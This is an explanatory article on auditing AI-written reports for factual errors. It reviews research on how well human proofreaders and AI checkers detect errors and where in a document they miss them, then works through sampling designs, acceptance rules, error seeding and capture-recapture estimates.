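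Readers can also miss an error because they expect the correct word. In an experiment in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, 91% of participants noticed the misspelling "systim" after "cosmos", but only 87% noticed it after "solar", where readers expect "system". Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) report in *What impacts success in proofreading?* that people often miss a wrong word that sounds like the right one, such as "see" for "sea".

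AI-written text has few spelling mistakes, so most of its errors are the kinds that proofreaders find hardest to catch. Its wording also tends to be predictable, which may encourage readers to skim.

### Where in the text proofreaders miss errors

Few proofreading experiments have tested whether an error's position affects how likely proofreaders are to catch it. Mouthaan and Vitello found little research on how features of a text affect proofreading, and most of it covers features such as line spacing, text size and word choice. They suggest giving proofreaders shorter sections and using more than one proofreader, but say both ideas still need testing.

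*The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959), a master's thesis, reports one of the few tests with results by position in the document. Ahr had 216 students proofread a 15-page geography chapter with typing errors planted at random. Different groups received between 6 and 120 errors per five pages. Averaged over the groups, students found 79% of the errors on pages 1 to 5, 79% on pages 6 to 10, and about 76% on pages 11 to 15. The small drop may be due to chance, or to Ahr changing the number of errors for most students on the last five pages.

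Ahr's main finding was that students missed a larger share of errors when errors were rare. Over the first ten pages, they found 71% of errors at the lowest density, 86% at 30 errors per five pages and 79% at the highest density. Even the lowest density was more than one error per page. The market report, with an error rate of 1%, has about one error every ten pages, so its reviewer might do worse.

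Ahr also tested whether a run of nearly clean pages makes readers careless. Students who had first read ten pages at the lowest error density found 74% of the errors on the last five pages, compared with 77% for those who had started at the highest density. The difference wasn't significant. This is mildly reassuring for a reviewer who has just read 20 correct pages, although noticing typos is much easier than checking facts.

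### Checking drafts against their sources

Proofreaders can find a typo by looking at the page, but a reviewer of an AI draft often has to check a source to find an error. To test this kind of review directly, researchers would plant factual errors at known positions in AI drafts and give reviewers the source documents. They would also record which sources each reviewer opened, because a reviewer may miss an error by not checking the source or by misreading it.

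*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a similar test with an AI reviewer instead of a person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and could look things up only a limited number of times.

| Lookups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (enough to check every line) | 100% |

Without looking anything up, the reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts. A person who knows the subject might recognize some errors from memory, but would still miss more where they opened fewer sources.

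### Students and GPT-4o on financial documents

FinED-Bench allows a rough comparison of people and models. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to plant errors in them. Five financial experts then checked the errors, leaving about four per document. Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents.

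| Type of error | Students: detection rate | Students: flags that were right | GPT-4o: detection rate | GPT-4o: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as impossible dates | 61% | 83% | 79% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge, such as misused terms | 45% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Reasoning, such as contradictions and wrong totals | 44% | 85% | 57% | 28% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than the two students did, but most of its flags were wrong. It even flagged the year 2025 as an impossible date. The scoring was strict, because a flag counted as right only if it also named the correct type of error. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had planted the errors and helped select the ones the researchers kept. Two students are also too few to represent professional reviewers.

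The GPT experiments in the Chinese test date from May 2025. On a smaller set of 56 English documents, GPT-5 found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were right. A larger share of GPT-4o's flags on the Chinese documents were false alarms.

### Position effects in AI checkers

FinED-Bench also reports separate results for errors in the first, middle and last thirds of a document. It concludes that models do best at the end and worst in the middle, but its table shows this pattern for only five of the nine models. The table below gives the scores in percent, though the paper doesn't name the measure.

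| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 7.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

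The advantage at the end is clearer than the weakness in the middle. Eight of the nine models scored higher on the last third than on the first, although Fin-R1 did so by only 0.01 points. The average scores across all nine are 7.1% for the first third, 6.5% for the middle third and 10.4% for the last third.

These results are weak evidence about current checkers. The models are old or small (those whose size is public have 7 to 14 billion parameters), and the table leaves out GPT-4o. The scores are also much lower than the detection rates elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3-14B, for example, found 38% of the errors overall but scored no higher than 23% in any third.

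Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, ran a better-controlled test of two reward models, which are AI judges that developers use to score answers when training other models. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 write texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, up to about 12 pages. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each text and similar but acceptable statements into another. A judge was right if it preferred the acceptable copy. Because the insertions were in the same places in both copies, a judge couldn't choose correctly just by noticing a break in the flow.

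One judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which writes out its verdict. It was least accurate when the errors were in the middle, much like the "lost in the middle" effect, and its accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer. The other was Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a small classifier that produces only a score. It was most accurate when the errors were near the end, and length affected it less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pairs of texts used to train such classifiers differ mostly in their later parts, so the classifiers learn to focus there. They present the results by position only as heat maps, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. Choosing the better of two copies is also a different task from finding an error in one.

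Qwen3-8B's scores rise from 13.0% at the beginning of a document to 16.8% at the end. A checker whose detection rate rose the same way would report 29% more errors at the end than at the beginning, even if errors were evenly spread.

### Kinds of errors that AI checkers miss

Newer systems find more errors, but their detection rates still vary widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* tested systems on scientific papers with planted errors. The strongest, which included versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with structured instructions, found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all errors, even in that field.

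Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information.

In FinED-Bench, GPT-4o found 91% of impossible dates and 90% of wrong units, but only 27% of incorrect legal references, 22% of calculation errors and none of the ambiguous statements. Ordinary software can check calculations much more reliably than GPT-4o if someone extracts the figures correctly.

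Checkers may also have trouble connecting different parts of a document. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human (2025)* found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in AI papers. The rate ranged from 67% for mistakes in formulas to 54% for those in cross-references, but with so few mistakes of each type, this difference could be due to chance. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 flags, making them more reliable than GPT-4o's flags on the financial documents.

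The prompt also affects how many errors an AI checker finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review? (2026)* tested two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 known errors in manuscripts. The models mentioned 12% of the errors when the prompt simply asked for a review, and 22% when it told them to verify the contents. With the simple prompt, neither model noticed a reversed trend, and both found fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text. So if someone asks a model for "feedback" on the market report and it doesn't mention a figure, that doesn't confirm the figure is correct.

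### When to combine people and models

Combining two checkers helps most when they miss different errors. If one finds a share *a* of the errors, the other finds a share *b*, and their misses are unrelated, then:

**share found by at least one = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)**

The students found 44% of the reasoning errors in the financial documents and GPT-4o found 57%. Together they would find 76% if they detected errors independently, but only 57% if the students found no errors that GPT-4o missed. Different AI systems can also complement each other. In Litvak's results, the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best system alone. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when several systems check the same paper.

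Combining checkers can also even out differences by position. Suppose an AI checker is better at the end, with a detection rate of 50% in the first file and 70% in the last, and works alongside the developers who looked for the Corner Case defect:

| | First file | Last file |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 61% | 36% |
| AI checker alone | 50% | 70% |
| At least one, if their misses are unrelated | 80% | 81% |
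| At least one, if they overlap as much as possible | 61% | 70% |

The AI checker's rates are invented, and no experiment has shown that current models would offset human reviewers' weak spots this closely. Much of the difference would remain if both checkers had the same weak spot. For example, if the AI checker had the same rates as the developers and its misses were unrelated to theirs, together they would find 85% of such defects in the first file and 59% in the last.

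People who use an AI checker have to spend time on its false alarms. In FinED-Bench, GPT-4o raised about one false alarm per 1,000 words. At that rate, it would raise about 30 in the 30,000-word market report, where it would also find about four of the six errors. At two minutes each, a person could check the roughly 34 flags in a little over an hour, compared with 20 hours for all 600 units. That is worth doing, but it would leave about two errors in the report, and the person would have no reason to look for them in the passages that GPT-4o hadn't flagged.

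A reviewer who sees the AI checker's flags first might also search less carefully elsewhere. However, Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier code review experiment in which a comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other types of bugs, and reminded them to look for a type they usually ignored. But that comment concerned a single bug, and reviewers who see a long list of flags may assume that someone has already checked the whole document. Reviewing a few sections before seeing the flags avoids this problem.

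Some errors are hard for both people and models to catch, such as a forecast on page 40 that contradicts the market definition on page 8. A second general reading may miss them for the same reason as the first. Having one reviewer follow each important figure and definition through the report, using a search tool to find every mention, works better. To find omissions, reviewers have to start from the sources, as with the summary of the 90-page study.

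## How to draw the sample for an audit

In this example, a report has 1,000 claims in five equal segments, with error rates of 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%. That makes 40 wrong claims, an overall error rate of 4%. The reviewer doesn't know these rates and has time to check 100 claims. We assume for now that the reviewer judges each claim correctly, so the only uncertainty comes from which claims are in the sample.

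A reviewer who checks the first 100 claims will find two errors on average and estimate an error rate of 2%, half the true rate. Checking more claims from the front doesn't help, because the first 400 also have an error rate of 2%. A random sample from the whole report gives an estimate of 4% on average. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide for American accountants, calls a sample representative if it is free from selection bias, even though its error rate won't exactly match the rate in the whole.

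### What to estimate

The number of claims to check depends heavily on the question:

| Question about the report | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| Is the error rate below 5%? | 60, if all of them are correct |
| What is the error rate, to within two points? | About 370 |
| Does the model make more errors in the last segment than in the first? | About 200 from each |
| Is every claim correct? | Nearly all 1,000 |

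The hardest thing to show is that a report contains no errors. If one of a report's 1,000 claims is wrong, the reviewer has to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of including it.

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how likely an AI-written document is to be entirely correct after a random check finds no false claims. They assume even odds beforehand that the document is entirely correct or contains a fixed number of false claims. If that number is two and the reviewer checks five claims, the probability is 82% for a document of 10 claims but 53% for one of 80, barely above the initial 50%. To reach at least 80%, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, 40 out of 80 or, by the same formula, 500 out of 1,000. The paper's simulations match the formula, but they used claims with known labels, so they confirm the arithmetic and not the assumptions about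 real documents.

The sample size depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate the share of wrong items or rule out a small, fixed number of them. Estimating the share takes about the same sample from 1,000 items as from 100,000. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, states that the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless there are very few of them. Similarly, when Bańka and Chudziak let the number of false claims grow with the document, at 20% of all claims, five checks were almost as informative for 80 claims as for 10. But someone who wants to rule out that a document contains two false claims has to check a fixed share of it, however long it is.

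To find omissions, a reviewer has to sample from the source, as with the summary of the 90-page study. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that failed to record some purchases. An auditor can find them by sampling later payments but not by sampling the recorded debts.

Claims also differ in importance. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had experts check 40 claims per report for *DeepFact*, a benchmark of AI-written research reports. In their example quotas, 40% of the sample comes from claims essential to the report's thesis and none from irrelevant ones. Within each level of importance, they favored claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. This is a good way to find serious errors, but the share of wrong claims in such a sample will usually be higher than the report's error rate.

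### Single claims or whole passages

The reviewer can scatter the 100 checks across the report or check every claim in a few passages. Checking whole passages may be quicker, because neighboring claims often rest on the same source. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), people checked summaries of about 200 words against long documents. They took a median of 41 seconds per claim overall, but 116 seconds per claim for the first five, while they were still getting to know the document.

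The drawback is that claims in the same passage, like those in the same report, tend to be right or wrong together. The design effect, 1 + ρ × (*n* − 1), therefore applies here too, with *n* as the number of claims per passage. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, dividing 100 claims by the design effect gives:

| Sample | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered claims | 1.0 | 100 |
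| 20 passages of 5 claims | 1.4 | 71 |
| 10 passages of 10 claims | 1.9 | 53 |
| 4 passages of 25 claims | 3.4 | 29 |

Passages of ten are therefore worthwhile only if they cut the time per claim roughly in half.

The correlation in real reports is uncertain. In the biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory, it was about 0.1 between neighboring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. The average over all pairs in a passage of ten claims is 0.02, so ten such passages would give about as much information as 85 independent claims. The correlation would be much higher in a table with a shifted column.

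Giving each passage a single overall rating is a poor shortcut because people's scores vary more than when they judge each clause separately. When Krishna and colleagues had people rate whole summaries on a 100-point scale, the scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 14.0 points. The standard deviation was 7.8 points when each score was the average of a person's right-or-wrong judgments of the clauses.

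### Random, systematic and stratified samples

For a simple random sample, software numbers the claims and draws 100 of them, with every possible set of 100 equally likely. For a systematic sample, the reviewer picks one of the first ten claims at random, then checks it and every tenth claim after it. For a stratified sample, the reviewer draws separately from each segment.

A stratified sample requires a decision about how many claims to take from each segment. Proportional allocation follows the segments' sizes, which means 20 claims from each. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall estimate by taking more claims from segments that are larger or more variable:

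**claims from a segment are proportional to segment size × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))**

| Segment | Error rate | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 3% | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 | 23 |
| 5 | 8% | 20 | 29 |

We can compare the designs by their standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate. It is 1.96 percentage points for a simple random sample, 1.95 for a proportional stratified sample and 1.88 with Neyman allocation. (These figures ignore the finite-population correction. It would lower all three by about 5%, because the sample covers a tenth of the report.)

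Stratifying by position hardly improves precision because it removes only the variation between segments. The variance of a single claim is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384, and differences between segments contribute only 0.0005 to it. The rest comes from within segments, where most claims are right and a few are wrong. Even if all 40 errors were in the last segment, a proportional stratified sample would still have a standard error of 1.79 points.

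Stratifying ensures that the sample covers each segment adequately. A simple random sample will usually contain between 13 and 27 claims from the last segment, while a proportional stratified sample always contains 20. A systematic sample also takes 20 from each segment, and doesn't require defining the segments in advance.

Neyman allocation needs more care. The reviewer has to weight each segment's error rate by the segment's share of the report, because the unweighted share of wrong claims in the sample would average 4.6% instead of 4%. The reviewer also has to guess the error rates before checking any claims. If the five rates were in reverse order, with the most errors at the beginning of the report, the allocation in the table would have a standard error of 2.12 points, which is larger than that of a simple random sample.

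Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, found that guessing which documents vary most in quality, and sampling more from those, can make estimates less accurate. They simulated many samples from translations that experts had already scored in full, and compared each estimate with the true average. Stratifying by document with proportional allocation reduced the estimates' average error by 8% for English to German and 14% for Chinese to English. Neyman allocation, which sampled more from documents where automatic quality scores predicted more variation, increased it by 25% and 23%. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with the experts' scores, so the method concentrated the sample on the wrong documents.

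Taking the same number from every group can be less accurate than simple random sampling if the groups differ in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 200 checked answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. A simple random sample would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. If a report's chapters differ greatly in length, the reviewer should therefore take more claims from the long ones.

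Stratifying helps most when the groups differ greatly in their error rates, and suspicion may separate right from wrong claims better than position does. Imagine that an AI checker flags 100 claims in the example report. Of these, 30 are wrong, as are 10 of the 900 it doesn't flag. With Neyman allocation, the reviewer checks 33 flagged and 67 unflagged claims. The standard error is 1.40 points, which would take about 195 claims in a simple random sample. The sample itself will contain around 11 errors, but weighting the two groups by size gives the correct estimate:

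**10% × 30% + 90% × 1.1% = 4%**

Unflagged claims matter even though few are wrong, because they make up most of the report. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of the reference answers in a test of database queries. The researchers checked all 73 answers they had flagged as suspicious and sampled the rest. Their estimate had a standard error of 2.7 points, and three quarters of the variance came from a group of answers that no one had examined.

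### Finding a block of damage

An editing pass or a skipped table cell can make 20 consecutive claims wrong, which is 2% of the claims in the example report. The probability that *n* randomly chosen claims all miss this block is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is 13% for a sample of 100 claims, and it takes 149 claims to bring it below 5%.

A systematic sample does much better. Checking every 20th claim takes only 50 checks and always includes one claim from the block, wherever it is. Checking every tenth claim always includes two. In Metzger's alignment test, checking every tenth segment would have included at least six from the run of 63 misplaced segments. This assumes that every claim in the block is wrong, and errors scattered through the block would be easier to miss.

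A fixed interval can match a pattern in the document. In a table with ten columns, every tenth cell is in the same column, so the reviewer would never check the other nine. Drawing one random claim from each successive group of ten avoids this problem. The sample will still include at least one claim from any block of 20, because every such block contains a complete group. This is probably the best default for a single long report. The reviewer can calculate the standard error as if the claims were a simple random sample, which will usually overstate the uncertainty slightly.

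If a sample includes only one or two claims from a block of wrong ones, they look like isolated errors, so the reviewer should also check the claims around each error. These extra checks show how far the errors extend, but they don't belong in the estimate of the error rate, because claims near an error are more likely than average to be wrong.

### How many claims to check for the overall error rate

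If 4 of 100 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, which is narrow enough to tell a fairly good report from a very bad one. Estimating a 4% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 370 claims, or 270 with the finite-population correction.

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of each summary gave much the same ranking of the summaries as a full check, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between people's scores rose by 30% to 40%. They also warned that a partial check may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. This wasn't a concern for the models they tested, which made many errors, but it is for current ones. Half of a 200-word summary contains a few dozen claims at most, while half of the example report contains 500,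 so the fraction is a poor guide to how much to check.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) states that "better models are harder to audit". Its proofs concern the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, but lower error rates also require larger samples to estimate with the same relative precision. To get a standard error equal to a quarter of the error rate, a reviewer needs to check about 380 claims if the rate is 4% and about 1,580 if it is 1%.

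Often the reviewer only needs to know whether the error rate is below some limit. If a random sample of *n* claims contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

A sample of *n* claims with no errors suggests an error rate below 3/*n*, so 100 correct claims suggest a rate below 3%, and 60 suggest a rate below 5%. At an error rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which is about 5% when *p* × *n* is 3. If the sample contains one error, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two errors it becomes 6.3.

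The rule applies only to the part of the report that the reviewer sampled. If the first 100 claims are all correct, the 3% limit applies to the text they represent, not to the last segment. If the reviewer checks 20 claims from the last segment and all are correct, the limit for that segment rises to 15%. In the example, where the last segment has an error rate of 8%, there is still a 17% chance that all 20 claims will be correct.

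The PCAOB uses the same reasoning in an example about a company's internal controls. If an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low, but if the auditor finds two or more failures, the risk is too high.

A test this strict also rejects many good reports. The table shows how often a reviewer would accept a report under each of two rules. Both rules accept a report with a 5% error rate about 5% of the time.

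| True error rate | 60 claims, none wrong | 93 claims, at most one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% |
| 4% | 9% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

A reviewer who makes 60 checks and allows no errors would reject almost half of the reports with an error rate of 1%. Allowing one error in 93 checks halves that share but requires 33 more checks.

Manufacturers use tables of such rules to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), or ISO 2859-1. It sets sample sizes according to an acceptance quality limit, which ISO defines as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. Inspection becomes stricter when quality falls and lighter when it stays good. ISO lists records and administrative procedures among the standard's uses, so it could cover AI-written reports too.

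However, the standard is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. It could suit a company that receives 50 similar reports a month from the same model and prompt, as long as a new model version counts as a new process. It fits a single report less well, because there is no series over which to tighten or relax inspection. The 1999 edition of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* told inspectors of an isolated batch to consult the operating characteristic curves, which plot the chance of acceptance against the true error rate. The table above gives these chances for two rules.

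### Whether one report can reveal its own decline

The example report has an error rate of 2% in the first segment and 8% in the last. A reviewer who draws a proportional stratified sample checks 20 claims from each segment and should expect to find 0.4 errors in the first and 1.6 in the last. There is about a 30% chance that the sample from the last segment will contain no more errors than the sample from the first.

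To find a difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the reviewer needs approximately:

**claims per segment = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

| Error rates to compare | Claims from each segment |
|---|---|
| 2% and 8% | About 200 |
| 2% and 5% | About 590 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |

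The reviewer needs about 200 claims from each segment, which is all the claims in both, to detect even a quadrupling of the error rate. A report of this length doesn't have enough claims to detect smaller differences.

This calculation is for testing whether the model tends to make more errors late in a report. Finding out which end of this particular report contains more errors takes fewer checks, about 100 claims from each segment, because checking all 200 would settle the question. That smaller sample is still twice the reviewer's budget.

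Auditing a single report will therefore rarely detect a decline in accuracy. A company that regularly gets similar reports can pool them, for example by checking 20 claims from the first segment and 20 from the last in each of ten reports, for a total of 400 checks. Sampling all five segments and testing for a steady trend would take about 750 checks, but it would also show errors that peak in the middle, which comparing only the first and last segments would miss.

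The analysis still has to treat each report as a single observation, as Huang and colleagues did with their 15 research reports. They drew 15 reports at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between two methods of checking claims. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The same procedure works for the difference between late and early error rates, but with only ten reports the interval may be too narrow.

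In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated longer AI-written texts, and none had used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The median sample was 170 items, and samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. The items were often whole responses instead of single claims. If an audit split 170 claims between early and late text, the sample would be far too small to reliably detect an increase from 2% to 8%.

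### When to check everything

A reviewer can estimate the error rate from a sample, but most of the errors will stay in the text. In the example, checking 100 random claims finds about four of the 40 errors. To correct the report, the reviewer has to check every claim, or at least the parts where errors are most common. At two minutes per claim, finding one error takes an average of 100 minutes in the first segment and 25 in the last. Checking the whole last segment would take under seven hours and find 16 of the 40 errors.

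The time a full check takes depends on the type of claim. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes two experts who each checked about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 AI research sessions, with the relevant web pages at hand. Each took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. At that speed, a full check of the example report would take three to six hours, about as long as checking 100 claims at two minutes each. But Huang and colleagues note that a single claim in a scientific report can take hours to verify, in which case even a sample of 100 may be impractical.

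A full check also makes sense when the document is short. Under the rule of three, an auditor must check 60 claims and find no errors to support a 5% limit on the error rate, so a memo with 60 claims might as well get a complete check. Sampling is also unnecessary for anything software can test throughout the document, such as whether totals add up or whether an edit changed text outside the requested section.

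The reviewer can check every claim for which even a small risk of error is too much, and sample the rest. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify relying on a sample, such as one where a single mistake could exceed the amount they can tolerate. In a market report, the claims to check individually might be the market size, the main forecast and every figure in the executive summary. The reviewer can add the errors found among these claims to the number estimated for the rest.

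A reviewer can also use a sample to decide whether a full check is necessary. The reviewer might check 60 claims, accept the report if none is wrong, and check everything or send the report back if two or more are. With one error, the reviewer could check 33 more claims and accept the report if those are all correct, though this second step raises the risk of accepting a bad report slightly above 5%. The reviewer should fix such rules in advance, because a reviewer who finds two errors may otherwise be tempted to keep sampling until the error rate looks acceptable. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* fixed its rules before anyone had judged an answer.

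## How to correct for errors the reviewers miss

The sampling calculations so far assume that the reviewer judges every claim correctly. In the report with 1,000 claims, the error rate rises from 2% in the first fifth to 8% in the last. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the first fifth, and that share falls in equal steps to 40% in the last, even a random sample will on average show a rise from only 1.6% to 3.2%. The overall error rate will appear to be 2.1% instead of 4%.

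Correcting these figures requires knowing how often the reviewer misses errors and how often the reviewer flags correct claims. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the terms used here:

**true error rate = (reported error rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)**

When errors are rare, the formula is very sensitive to false flags. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether items from different reviewers were similar. On a test set, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, a false-flag rate of 3.2%. If a checker of claims had the same rates, a reported error rate of 4% would mean a true rate of about 1%, and the formula would give a negative number for any reported rate below 3.2%. Confirming every flag is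 better because it brings the false-flag rate close to zero. The true rate is then the reported rate divided by the detection rate.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors throughout a document, so the reviewer has to measure the detection rate in each part of a long document and correct each part's error count separately.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Airports do much the same when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

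Suppose someone plants 20 errors in each third of a report. Reviewers then read the whole report without knowing where these seeded errors are. They find some of them, along with some natural errors, meaning ones the model made.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors found, out of 20 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Natural errors found | 8 | 7 | 8 |
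| Estimated natural errors | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Natural errors still in the text | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The reviewers found about the same number of natural errors in each third, so the report seemed equally accurate throughout. Once the count is corrected for missed errors, the last third has twice as many errors as either of the others. It contains 12 of the 17 errors that the reviewers missed.

These estimates are rough because the counts are small. Finding 8 of 20 seeds is compatible with a detection rate from 19% to 64%, which would put the natural errors in the last third between 13 and 42, compared with 8 to 14 in the first third. If we also allow for chance in which natural errors the reviewers found, the last third could have from 0.9 to 4.7 times as many errors as the first. Doubling is still the best estimate, but one report isn't enough to confirm it. Even an unlimited number of seeds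 would narrow the range only to about 1.1 to 3.7, because the reviewers found just eight natural errors in each of these thirds. The evidence that the reviewers missed more at the end is stronger, because if detection were constant, a gap as large as 16 seeds found in the first third and 8 in the last would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

Planting many errors can also change how people read. The market report has about six errors in 600 claims, and 60 seeds would raise its error rate from 1% to 11%. In Ahr's proofreading experiment, students found a larger share of typing errors when errors were more common. The correction still works for the seeded report, because reviewers look for seeded and natural errors together. But the same reviewers may well find a smaller share of the errors in an ordinary report. A company that receives many similar reports can avoid most of this problem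 by spreading the 60 seeds over ten of them, with two in each third of each report.

### How realistic the planted errors must be

The calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as natural ones. *Seeded Faults and Their Locations Design* (2011) gives the difficulty of making representative errors as a main reason few software teams use the method.

Researchers disagree about whether planted or real defects are harder to find. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Musa and others that planted software defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the corrected counts too low. In a 2005 conference paper, Andrews concluded that defects people plant by hand are harder to find than real ones, while defects that a program generates by small mechanical changes resemble real ones. That study measured whether automatic tests exposed the defects, so its results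 may not apply to human readers.

If natural errors are harder to find than seeded ones by the same factor throughout the document, the trend is unaffected. If natural errors in the example were only half as easy to find as the seeds in every third, the true counts would be 20, 20 and 40, and the last third would still have twice as many as the first. A difference that varies with position can distort the trend. Suppose the seeds are spelling mistakes, and the reviewer reads every page but stops opening sources halfway through. The reviewer would find the spelling mistakes equally well throughout, so the seed results wouldn't show that invented figures in the second half were being missed.

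The safest errors to plant are ones that people have already confirmed in earlier reports by the same model, with the same mix of types in each third of the document. Researchers used this method in the software inspections that Briand and colleagues analyzed, putting back defects that the documents' writers had made or that had come to light later in development. If no such errors are available, the test of AI reviewers in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* has examples to copy. Its researchers changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results, and strengthened "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". They also reversed conclusions and trends but left the supporting statements unchanged.

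Seeding errors can also test AI checkers, and can reveal that a checker catches very few of them. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from ten sources and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries.

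Someone also has to remove the seeds afterward. QATestLab's *What Is Software Bug Seeding?*, a software testing company's blog post, warns that testers often forget to do this and that removing planted errors can create new ones. It recommends seeding a separate copy. For a report, the reviewers can read the seeded copy while someone with the list of seeds transfers only the corrections of natural errors to the original. A file comparison then confirms that nothing else has changed.

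### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who independently check the same document can estimate how many errors remain, without planting any. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 of these are the same.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
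|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 12 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 8 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 24 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the 20 errors that the second reviewer found are half of all errors, the total is 40:

**total errors ≈ first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors in common**

Together the reviewers found 32 different errors, so about eight remain unseen. Chapman's variant of the formula adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it estimates 39 errors in total, with a 95% confidence interval from 32, the number already found, to about 48. It also works when the reviewers find no errors in common, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six versions in simulations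 and found Chapman's the best for deciding whether a document needs another inspection.

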